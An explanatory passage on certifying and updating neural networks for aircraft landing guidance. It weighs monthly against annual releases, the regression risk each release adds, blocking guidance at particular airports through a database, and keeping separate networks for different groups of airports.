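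A fixed network does not change between flights, but a new version can still give a different answer to the same picture as the previous one. The policy therefore depends on how thoroughly the company validates each version and on somebody being able to maintain the product. In August 2025, the drone maker Destinus announced that it would acquire Daedalean and use its technology in unmanned aircraft, so another company could become responsible for reproducing and updating the older networks.

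Monthly releases would repair faults sooner than annual ones, but each release reopens the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. After a weakness is found, the average wait for the next release is about two weeks with monthly releases and six months with annual ones. Supporters of frequent updates can argue that it is wrong to leave a known fault in service when a repair is ready. However, if every release had a 2% chance of causing a serious loss that the regression test missed, 12 monthly releases would have a 22% chance of causing at least one. More test flights would reduce that risk, but the applicant would have to pay for them every month.

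When the fault affects only a few airports, the operator can block guidance there through the database within days, without changing the network. This protects passengers while the engineers prepare a larger, less frequent release. A fault that could appear anywhere, such as a tendency to mistake rivers for runways, is a stronger reason for a quick update. Even then, the operator may have to suspend the system until the new version passes its tests.

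An applicant could also keep the old network for the original airports and install a second one for the new airports, with the database selecting between them. The original network would stay exactly as approved, so retraining could not cause forgetting at the original airports. The applicant would still have to verify the selection software and show that the onboard computer can run either network in time. This could work well for two or three groups of airports, but with dozens of networks, the applicant would have to check whether each fault found in one also exists in the others.
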